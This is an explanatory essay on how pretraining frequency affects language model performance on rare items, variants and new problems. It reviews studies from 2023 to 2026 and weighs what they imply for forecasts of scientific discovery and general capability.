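# What persistent frequency effects would imply for AI novelty and forecasts of general capability

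## What frequency effects are, and four kinds of novelty

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Pretraining is the first stage of that learning. In pretraining text, a few words, names and kinds of task appear very often, while most appear rarely. For example, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted about 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the public training data for OLMo 2, a family of models.

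Pretraining frequency is how often an item, a phrasing or a task occurs in the text a model is pretrained on. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders have to estimate this frequency, usually from word counts in public collections or from the number of entries about a person or place in a database such as Wikidata. A frequency effect is better performance on common items or tasks than on rare ones of equal intrinsic difficulty. The effect is persistent if it remains after models grow larger, receive good prompts or go through reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers through written intermediate steps.

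Almost everyone accepts that frequency effects exist, but people disagree about what they imply for unsolved problems. The ceiling view is that dependence on frequency limits how novel a model's work can be. The scaling view is that larger models and more training overcome this dependence. The search view is that novelty depends on generating many candidates and checking them, so the quality of the checker matters more than the model's bias towards the familiar. A checker is any procedure that tells right candidates from wrong ones, such as a proof assistant, a program's tests or a laboratory experiment. It is often part of a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and feedback.

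Even if frequency effects persist in models, they may not limit what a whole system of model, harness and checker can do. People on all sides tend to confuse the question about models with the question about systems.

### Why next-word training favours common text

The argument that pretraining has lasting effects on models goes back to *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). "Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it. The researchers considered what problem a system developed to solve, then looked for difficulties when people use it for something else. They compare these difficulties to human back pain, since we walk upright on a mammalian spine that evolved for life on four legs.

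In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the word that really came next gets a higher one. A task with many worked examples in the text therefore gets many adjustments, and a rare task gets few. The network also picks up strong expectations about which strings of words are plausible at all. Bayes' rule shows why those expectations matter:

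P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is the output probability, which is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the task. It should not matter for a task with exactly one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, because P(input | output) is zero for every wrong answer. But a trained network's estimates are never exact, so it gives near misses some likelihood, and the output probability then affects which answer it chooses. Suppose the right decoding fits the ciphertext nine times better than a near miss, but the near miss is a hundred times more common as a sentence. The wrong answer then wins by about eleven to one. McCoy and colleagues expect a model's errors to look as if it did this calculation, but they don't assume that it literally does.

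GPT-4's errors did look like that. Given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a cipher that moves each letter twelve places along the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

### From GPT-4 to o1

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. In some comparisons, they tested a common form of a task against a rare form of the same complexity. For instance, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and is about 60 times more common on the internet than one that shifts by two. GPT-4 translated English into ordinary Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant with 23%. In other comparisons, they kept the task fixed and varied the probability of the output by taking sentences from a news site, replacing some of the words with unlikely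 ones, and then shuffling the result. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the most likely sentences to 13% on the least likely when decoding the thirteen-letter cipher, and from 97% to 53% when reversing a list of words. The probability of the input had a smaller effect.

They argued only that rare cases are harder for these models but not impossible. They used plain prompts, knowing that better prompting raises the scores.

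A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran some of the same tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason. Output probability still mattered a good deal. Accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. But the gaps between common and rare task variants had mostly closed. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, the rare variant, with 99.9%.

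A difference can't show up in scores that high, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort lists in which every word began with "i", and decode ciphers whose answers were improbable sentences. o1 again did better on the common variant of both tasks. It also used far more reasoning tokens (the units of text in its hidden working) on the rare acronyms and ciphers, even where accuracy was equal.

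o1 is an old model now and nobody should read its percentages as current. What carries over is the method, because a test that a model nearly aces says little about whether the effect has gone.

Two later papers fit the pattern. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, ordinary chat models tended to produce coherent text with the wrong structure, while reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed the encryption pattern more closely but made mistakes applying it. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that were given standard problems with one rule deliberately changed and kept reverting to the usual rule. These are individual failures, so they show that this happens but not how often.

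### Measurements from 2026

The newer studies are better at isolating causes. Chan and colleagues watched a frequency effect form during training. They asked models questions such as which country is larger, France or Brazil. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but France is mentioned three times as often in OLMo 2's training text. Early in training, models of every size favored the name with more mentions. Later they went by the order of the names in the question, and only the two largest OLMo 2 models, with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), went on to compare the areas. Partial knowledge does not explain the early preference for frequent names, because the preference also dominated in eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller or lesser item, where the famous name is typically the wrong answer.

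The same researchers trained small models of 163 million parameters on text in which every country appeared about equally often. This weakened the models' early reliance on frequency, which is good evidence that the uneven frequency of countries in natural text causes it. In models trained on natural text, the bias faded over training but never vanished.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, looked at whole test scores. They trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on different text collections and measured how far each collection's vocabulary matched a given test, using

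−Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the test and P(w) its share in the collection. The sum is large when a test leans on words that the collection seldom contains. For the largest model, the collection with the lower figure gave the higher accuracy on all eight tests that the researchers plotted. Collections differ in quality too, so they then filtered documents within a single collection. Each bit of improvement in the match brought about 14 points of accuracy on the tests they had aimed at, and no steady change on four others. These were small models without later training, scored by which answer they found most probable, and word frequency has its most direct influence in exactly that setting.

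When the task stays the same, replacing common single words with rare ones lowers language models' scores only slightly on average. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests this with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that cover 67 features of English grammar and are filled with words from different frequency bands. A typical word in the common band occurs about eleven times in a million words of English, and one in the rarest band about once in fourteen million. Seven openly available base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families scored only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower on the rarest band than on the common one. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 lost the most, so larger size did not prevent the drop here.

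The losses, though, were concentrated in contrasts that depend on knowing something about the particular word. One such contrast requires knowing that somebody can be "lugged" but not "lolled". Accuracy on these contrasts fell by as much as 18 points when the researchers asked the models outright whether each sentence was acceptable. Accuracy held steady or rose on contrasts that depend on overt endings such as the plural. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, found a similar division when they altered words in test questions. Performance depended on overlap with pretraining text, but less so for formal grammar than for other knowledge.

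Some of the apparent frequency effect is due to the difficulty of the sentences, which people struggle with too. On the contrasts where models declined, three native speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7% on the pairs they felt able to judge. After White and Arase discarded items that the speakers did not support, the models' decline on those contrasts shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

That problem is worse for phrasing. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite school mathematics problems in more common and rarer words, and kept the 738 pairs that three annotators agreed had the same meaning. Accuracy was about eight points higher on the common wording, and whenever a model solved a problem in rare wording, it also solved it in common wording. But the rare versions were about two school grades harder to read and had more deeply nested sentences, so it is doubtful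 that the paired versions had "equal intrinsic difficulty".

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) controlled for difficulty better. Its 15,000 questions ask for explanations, such as why a certain person could not have voted for a certain South Korean president (the person was born decades too late). Questions about well-known and obscure entities use the same reasoning templates, so they differ only in how well known the entities are.

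| What varied | Model | Common (% correct) | Rare (% correct) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of mathematics problems (Lu and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8 | 80.5 | 8.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5 | 63.6 | 8.0 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7 | 60.7 | 8.0 |
| Fame of people and places (Toroghi and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | 43.4 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 | 3.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 43.8 | 2.4 |
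| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 0.7 |
| | o3 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 0.6 |

All five models did worse on obscure entities, but o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two that the paper singles out as reasoning models, did only slightly worse. With 7,500 questions in each half, the standard error of the difference is around 0.8 points, so those two differences could be due to chance.

When the task is to recall facts and not to reason with them, fame matters more, at least for some models. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to state everything they knew about an entity and compared the output with reference texts. GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the reference facts for obscure entities and 47% for the most popular ones, while the share of its statements that the texts supported fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on both measures with popularity. Llama 4 Scout covered about 9%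 whatever the popularity. The prompt told models to expect fewer facts about less popular subjects, which may account for part of GPT-5.4's restraint. (How recall of rare facts changes with model size is a matter for the scaling view.)

The 2026 evidence supports a frequency effect that is real, often small, and concentrated in tasks that need specific knowledge of the rare thing, though stronger models than any in these comparisons have appeared since. The effect may not be unique to machines. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday causal reasoning, and seemingly arbitrary changes in framing affected the accuracy of both. Framing is not the same as frequency, but the result is a reason to be wary of concluding that a reasoner cannot handle anything new just because its performance is uneven.

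### Four kinds of novelty

"New" can mean several things, and most of the experiments above concern its mildest senses.

A rare item is documented somewhere but seldom appears in training data. One example is the Donald L. Conner House, an entity in Giordano and Razniewski's benchmark. GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as its architect and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference text contradicts both claims.

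A rare variant is a familiar procedure in an unfamiliar form, such as sorting a list into reverse alphabetical order or writing a routine program in an obscure programming language. The difficulty comes from the procedure, and the materials may be ordinary.

A new combination joins known parts that nobody has joined before. In one of White and Arase's program-generated test sentences, a songster imagines that a bhikkhuni (a Buddhist nun) edifies herself, which presumably no one had written before. A proof that links two established theorems from distant fields is also a new combination, so new combinations range from trivial to very important.

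A new concept is an idea that cannot be stated in terms already on record. Georg Cantor's discovery in the 1870s that infinite collections come in different sizes is arguably an example. But he defined two collections as the same size if their members can be matched one to one, and mathematicians already had the words for that. Most concepts look like combinations once somebody has explained them, so anyone who claims that models can or cannot produce new concepts needs to explain how to tell the two apart.

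Researchers often call all of these "out of distribution", meaning unlike a model's training data. The phrase is of little use unless one specifies what is unlike that data. For example, decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by twelve places is an unusual task, even if the answer is an everyday sentence. Decoding the popular thirteen-place version is a more familiar task, but the answer is unusual if it is a shuffled sentence.

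What is new to the model can also differ from what is new to the world. An unpublished memo or yesterday's news is new to a model that has not seen it, though other people already know it. A theorem that nobody has proved is new to both. A result in a forgotten paper may seem new to every living expert even though it was in the model's training text. Tests with rare items and rare variants mostly test how a model handles what is new to it. Scientific discovery requires finding something new to the world, so drawing conclusions about discovery from these tests takes an additional argument.

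### How an effect can persist while the gap closes

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's chance of success p depends on frequency as follows:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·log₁₀(frequency)

The left side is the log-odds of success, a represents general ability, and the slope b represents the strength of the frequency effect. Let b = 1 throughout, and let a rise from −2 to 1 as models improve.

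| | 100,000 occurrences | 10 occurrences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −2 | 95% | 27% | 68 points |
| a = 1 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 points |

The slope is unchanged, while the gap has fallen from 68 points to 12. The problem has nearly gone if we count successes, but if we count failures, the weaker model failed on rare items about 15 times as often as on common ones, and the stronger model does so about 48 times as often. Both views are right, which is one reason why people keep having the same argument over "persistence". The example also resembles what happened with o1, since making a task harder amounts to lowering a, which widens the gap again.

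The curve cannot be extended to zero occurrences to predict how a model will do on problems that nobody has seen. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula predicts certain failure for every model, however able. A common fix is to add a small constant to the frequency, but the prediction at zero then comes from the constant and not from any data. Adding 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance of success, and adding 0.01 gives it 27%.

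The deeper trouble is that the formula counts whole items, and unseen problems are often made of frequent parts. Most sentences of any length are new as wholes, and readers manage them. White and Arase's data give a rough idea of how far parts can carry a model. They checked neighbouring content words, such as a verb and its object, against a large collection of American English. In the original grammar benchmark 9% of these word pairs were missing from the collection; in the rarest version 86% were. Average accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. (A pair that is missing from that collection may still occur in pretraining text, which is far larger.)

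A model can also do badly at a task whose parts are all frequent. Models before o1 were worse at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order, even though both tasks use the same words and letters. The rule for combining the parts must also be familiar, or the model must be able to work it out. In a sentence, the parts are words and the rule is grammar, which every page of training text illustrates. Nobody has yet specified the parts of an open problem in mathematics or biology, so we can't put their frequency into the formula.

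## The case that frequency dependence limits novelty

The ceiling view turns the frequency effect into a forecast. As a list of premises with a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Models do worse on things that are rare in their pretraining text than on common things of equal difficulty.
2. This drop persists as models grow larger, receive better prompts and go through reasoning training.
3. New problems lie at the rare end, at or near zero occurrences.
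4. General capability, meaning the ability to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, requires success on new problems.
5. Progress with models of this kind will therefore stall short of general capability.

The measurements support the claim that frequency effects exist and, less firmly, that they persist. But persistence alone doesn't imply that progress will stall. o1 still favoured probable answers, yet it formed the rare kind of acronym correctly 99.9% of the time. Someone who expects a stall needs a reason to think that performance collapses on new problems rather than declining slightly. Most of the serious work on the ceiling view therefore tries to argue from rare problems to new ones, and the people who make this argument mean quite different things by "new".

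### Reasoning that fails on new combinations

The sharpest collapse in performance comes from models trained on a small artificial dataset. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, hypothesised that a model's step-by-step reasoning reproduces reasoning patterns from its training data. If so, success should depend on how far a problem departs from that data, not on the model's design or size. Outsiders can't see what commercial models were trained on, so the researchers created their own data and trained models on it from scratch.

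The "texts" in this world are strings of two to six letters. One of the two main operations replaces each letter with the letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical task chains two operations, and the model has to write out the intermediate string before it answers. A response counted as correct only if the reasoning and the answer both matched exactly.

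| Test problems | Exact match |
|---|---|
| The same chains as in training | 100% |
| A new chain of operations that had both appeared in training | 0.01% |
| A chain that includes a familiar operation and an unseen one | 0% |
| A chain made only of unseen operations | 0% |

The 0.01% result matters most because that test is about the simplest new combination possible. The models had practised moving a letter as part of other chains, but when they had to do it twice in a row, they wrote the correct intermediate steps every time and then almost always gave a wrong answer. Another test reversed the order of operations for models that had learned to replace letters and then move one. The order doesn't affect the result, and these models gave the right answer every time even though they always wrote the wrong steps. It is hard to believe that they were working out the answer from the steps.

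Changes in length and format also hurt performance. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained only on chains of a certain length failed on other lengths. Inserting one stray symbol into the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing a symbol, and noise did the most harm in the string or the names of the operations.

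Zhao and colleagues found much the same behaviour in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two ordinary pretrained models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion), on data from the artificial world.

### Whether toy models stand for large ones

A model trained on three chains of operations can fit its data just as well by memorising three procedures as by learning the general rule "do one operation, then do the other", so training does little to favour the rule. Ordinary text contains an enormous variety of procedures joined in different ways, so learning how joining works would improve a model's predictions more. The experiment varied model size almost 50,000-fold but kept the world tiny throughout. It is good evidence that greater size doesn't overcome the limits of very narrow training data, but much weaker evidence about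 models trained on broad data.

The tests on Llama and Qwen partly answer this objection, since both models were pretrained on a wide range of text. But the researchers chose material on which both models at first gave random answers, then trained them on it with the same narrow sort of examples. Broad pretraining evidently doesn't make a narrowly trained skill flexible. The tests leave open whether a model would also fail if someone explained the new task to it in plain English.

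Performance on previously unseen chains also recovered quickly once they made up about 15 in every 100,000 training examples, which is odd if frequency dependence sets a firm limit. A defender can reply that nobody has such examples for an unsolved problem. That reply is fair where nobody can recognise a correct solution, but weaker where a checker can pick out a model's own rare successes for it to learn from.

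Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which is easy to over-read:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Loss measures error, and B is the largest loss possible on any example. Δ is the distance between the distributions of the training and test problems, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they don't overlap. The number of training examples is n, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula gives an upper bound on how badly a model can do on unfamiliar problems, so even a model that solved every new problem would satisfy it. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is at least B, which no model's loss can exceed anyway. The theorem therefore gives no information about problems that don't overlap with the training data, and for those the argument depends entirely on the experiments.

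### Einstein's falling observer

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) discusses new concepts using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case to derive the result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and invents an explanation for it. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on its theorem-proving system AlphaProof, argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that scientific invention requires.

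The argument rests on how Einstein arrived at general relativity. When he began in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity made almost no errors. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed (its inertial mass) equals the mass on which gravity acts. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Zahavy adds that a system seeking the most compact description might well have preferred Vulcan to curved space, since curved geometry makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

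Einstein instead imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. He also imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see every released object drop at the same rate, just as on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which is the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this idea by simulating a bodily experience that physics had no words for yet, and that a system confined to text can't do the same. Zahavy's proposed remedy is a world model, a system that simulates an environment in which a program can act. Richard Sutton's similar complaint, that language models don't learn from the consequences of their own actions, points towards the search view.

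Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's postulates could plausibly derive general relativity. It could also find the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years, when they discarded a nearly correct equation in 1913 because they wrongly thought it failed to reproduce Newton's law in weak fields. Zahavy also grants that a model could plausibly notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, and that ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark where the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, already tests an abductive leap. But in Zahavy's view, models still cannot imagine the scene that prompts the leap. Zahavy holds that every field needs such leaps, though the proposal of world models is tailored to the physical sciences and mathematics would need a different kind of simulation.

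The claim is narrower than the title suggests and has little support. Einstein's report that words seemed to play no role in his thinking is evidence of how one person reached the equivalence principle, and there may be other ways to reach it. Physicists already knew that inertial and gravitational mass were equal but could not explain why, so a system asked to explain such coincidences would have had a reason to look there. "Falling", "acceleration" and "gravity" were also common words, so the principle, like Cantor's sizes of infinity, may count as a new combination of old ideas. The direct test would be to train a capable model only on text from before 1907 and see how it approaches the problem.

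### New language and the people who make it

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that the limit on novelty lies outside the individual mind. The magazine that published the essay in 2026 introduced it by noting that OpenAI had reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a few days earlier. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, including discoveries that people never could. His examples include chess, mathematics and protein folding. He classes protein folding as "hypernormal" science because researchers no longer disagree about what the entities are and how they relate.

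Collins argues that frontier science is different because scientists are still deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. People credited a 1980s program called BACON with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but its data already fitted those laws, whereas Kepler first had to separate signal from noise. Collins thinks groups make such decisions, in a language they develop as they go. No individual establishes a new scientific vocabulary, just as no individual controls how English changes. Language models imitate membership of a group very well by absorbing what it has written, but they don't take part when its members work out how to talk about something unforeseen.

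Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, develop the point with a case from gravitational-wave physics. In a 2014 study, physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper in their field. Such decisions draw on tacit knowledge, which experts learn from one another and mostly never write down. In terms of the frequency argument, this knowledge has a pretraining frequency near zero, however much text a company collects.

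This seems the best available reason to expect trouble at zero frequency, because it explains why the information is missing. But if the obstacle is that models are outside the conversation among scientists, they could join it. Scientists who use a model every day show it drafts, failed experiments and half-formed doubts that never reach print, and they can adopt terms it suggests. Collins's own answer to whether machines can reproduce human intelligence is "Not yet". By his standard, a discovery exists only once a community has established it, which means a lone human genius can't make one either. The fair comparison is therefore between a community with AI systems and one without them.

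### Outside the convex hull

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) present a more mathematical version of the ceiling view and try to define the boundary exactly. They define a task as beyond a model's reach if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, requires causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't encode, or concerns something that first became available after the training data ends. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

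The evidence comes from a single short-circuit experiment with diodes, comparing real measurements with data from scripts written by a language model. The model worked once from basic parameters and once with the full procedure. The generated voltages, currents and resistances satisfied Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while the real ones were off by about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms because real instruments are noisy. With the full procedure, the script also kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, so it never entered the range where the diodes matter. The voltage error is a real failure of physics, but the overly exact fit looks like the result of a script that calculated one quantity from the other two and left out the noise. Neither error tells us much about discovery, since inventing readings would be fraud and a scientist who wants to know what a circuit does will measure it.

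The criterion itself has a worse problem, which Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun had pointed out in 2021. In high dimensions, nearly every new point lies outside the convex hull of the old ones. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of old points exceeds roughly

2^(d/2) / d

In 100 dimensions, the formula requires about 11 trillion points, comparable to the number of tokens in a large pretraining collection. Kimuya and colleagues report that language models typically use 512 or more dimensions to represent a token, and at 512 the formula requires about 10⁷⁴ points. Real data are not spread evenly through a ball, but Balestriero and his co-authors also found new images outside the hull of real image collections. Models routinely handle such images. Because nearly everything falls outside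 the hull, including what models do well, being outside it can't be used to identify the problems on which they will fail.

How hard a problem is depends on whether the model has learned the right rule, not on whether the problem lies inside the hull. Someone who fits a straight line to points between 0 and 10 can accurately predict the value at 1,000 if the relationship is linear. But although 1 lies between 0 and 2, knowing that both of those are even doesn't help determine whether 1 is. Reducing the representation to a few meaningful dimensions could make the distinction between inside and outside useful again, but the answer would depend on which dimensions one picks, and Kimuya and colleagues ask only for "an appropriate vector space".

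Taken literally, their condition on dates is no better. It implies that no model could summarize this morning's newspaper, even though a model can read the newspaper in its prompt.

Looser uses of the term "training distribution" have the opposite weakness. If the distribution includes everything that can be made by recombining existing text at any level of abstraction, hardly anything falls outside it. People then tend to discover that a problem was outside the distribution only after a model has failed on it. The boundary is useful for forecasting only if people draw it before the test.

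### Why models that know so much had discovered so little

Many people came to the ceiling view by looking at the models' track record. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had more or less memorised human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see that this pointed to a cure. He was asking about the kind of new combination for which wide knowledge should be the main advantage. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He said this was mainly because models were not yet skilled enough, but he had no real answer to why knowing more hadn't already helped. He thought they were on the cusp of connecting what they knew in biology.

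Two years later, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) reported no conceptual discovery by a language model comparable to August Kekulé's realisation that benzene is a ring, which came to him after a daydream about a snake biting its tail.

In early 2025, Cole Wyeth claimed on the forum LessWrong that language models had "never done anything important" and had produced no novel insight in any science. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski quoted the claim and asked for counterexamples. Demski had heard of a chemist who got a failed synthesis to work after a model diagnosed the problem, and who then could find no trace of the idea online. Others cited a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. Models had suggested a conjecture for the paper and found a cleaner proof of it than the human one, but they had also produced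 many wrong proofs. Wyeth barely changed position, partly because people had already proved the results. One participant objected that crediting every joint insight to the human until models can do the whole job alone would make a gradual change look sudden.

Wyeth also said in the thread what would disprove the claim, which was an AI proof of any open conjecture that nobody had made up for the purpose. AI systems have since produced such proofs, so the original claim no longer holds. Wyeth had begun to change position before the largest results arrived. Late in 2025, Wyeth admitted underestimating how far reasoning models could scale, but still saw no very convincing original insights from them. In early 2026, Wyeth conceded a bet that the length of software tasks models can complete would level off below eight hours, and by then thought very short timelines to advanced AI were more likely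 than not.

Daniel Litt, a sceptical mathematician, changed his view in the same direction. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him on a bet he made in March 2025, at three to one, that by 2030 AI tools would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet.

Patel's doubts have shifted to how models acquire skills. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He complained that companies train skills such as web browsing and spreadsheet work into models one at a time, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn on the job as people do. A model that can't learn that way could still make discoveries.

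Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised a similar concern when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and contrasted that student with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. The novelty at issue is mostly rare variants and unfamiliar tasks. Sutskever didn't present this weakness as a permanent limit, since he took human learning as proof that a better method exists. His remarks support the claim that present methods are inefficient more than the claim that they will stall, because a company can compensate for inefficiency with more data and computing power as long as it can get more of both.

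The track record has also changed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *How much has discovery accelerated?* in August 2026. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, with no dramatic change for optimisations (better solutions to problems that already have a solution). These are loose readings of public data, and companies may be keeping other discoveries private. Even so, the question has shifted from why models discover nothing to why they discover much more in some fields than in others, and a general ceiling on novelty explains that unevenness poorly.

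### How much novelty general capability requires

General capability clearly requires success on the milder kinds of new problems, but it is less obvious that it requires success on more radical ones. A lawyer's next case is a new combination of familiar elements, and a mechanic meets rare variants every week. A system whose performance collapsed on these could not do ordinary human work. However, the evidence for such a collapse comes mainly from models in very small artificial worlds, and larger models have since produced new mathematics.

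Zahavy and Collins have a better case that something is missing, but their case concerns the invention of concepts and vocabularies, which few jobs require. Almost no physicist has had an idea on the scale of the equivalence principle, yet we don't usually conclude that physicists lack general intelligence. The argument works only if the same kind of novelty is both beyond models and required for general capability, and its defenders tend to establish each claim for a different kind.

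If general capability is defined more strictly, as the ability to carry on all of science without people, then a failure to invent concepts would matter a great deal, because research would slow down wherever a field needed a new one. But AI systems with this limit could still be able to do nearly all existing jobs, including most laboratory work. The limit would also matter only if people didn't supply the missing concepts. On Zahavy's own account, a person could supply Einstein's postulates and a model could plausibly do the rest, including correcting a mistake that held Einstein up for two years.

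## The case that scale and reasoning training overcome the limit

Proponents of scaling accept that models learn common things first, but think they learn rarer things as they grow. The best-known early statement of this view is Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen reasoned that a network first lowers its prediction error by learning spelling, grammar and common facts. Most of the remaining error comes from passages that take rarer knowledge or some reasoning to predict, so a larger network can improve further only by learning to predict them. Amodei made a similar argument when he told Patel that models mostly weren't skilled enough yet to make big discoveries.

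For scale and reasoning training to overcome the limit on new problems, larger models must need fewer exposures to learn something. They must also learn methods as well as answers, and combine what they have learned in ways they have never seen. Some of these claims could be true and others false, since a model could be bad at recalling obscure dates and still be good at new proofs.

### Rare facts and model size

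Early measurements showed how strongly recall depends on repetition. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. People who could see the relevant text did best on the obscure questions, so those questions weren't harder in themselves. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, it did much worse on those that had lost many documents, so repetition probably caused the higher accuracy.

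Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. Extending that trend, the researchers estimated that good performance would take about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, provides a much broader and more current measurement. The test has 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year in which a minor museum opened. Li sorted them into seven tiers of obscurity using a ladder of six increasingly capable models. A question belongs to the tier of the first model on the ladder that answers it correctly, or to the seventh tier if none does. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. The gain varied a lot by tier:

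| Tier | 1 (best known) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (most obscure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per tenfold increase in size | 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

Most models can already recall the easiest facts, but nearly all open models still can't recall the hardest. The strongest closed models do better. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 67% of tier-six questions, and the best models correctly answered 22–28% of tier-seven questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

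The line is straight partly because of how the test was built. The models that define the first five tiers range from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters, so if each model correctly answered all and only the questions in tiers up to its own size, scores would rise about 17 points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models were no better at recalling obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month for models of a fixed size. Better training evidently helps a model of a given size to reason, but doesn't increase the number of obscure facts it can hold.

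Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis in the first version of the paper, which Li had produced in about four days with AI agents. They flagged 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and found that the paper's size estimates for closed models depended too heavily on the scoring rule to be reliable. But they still found no improvement over time in any check they made. Li then simplified the scoring and dropped 89 flawed questions, which made the relationship between size and accuracy slightly tighter.

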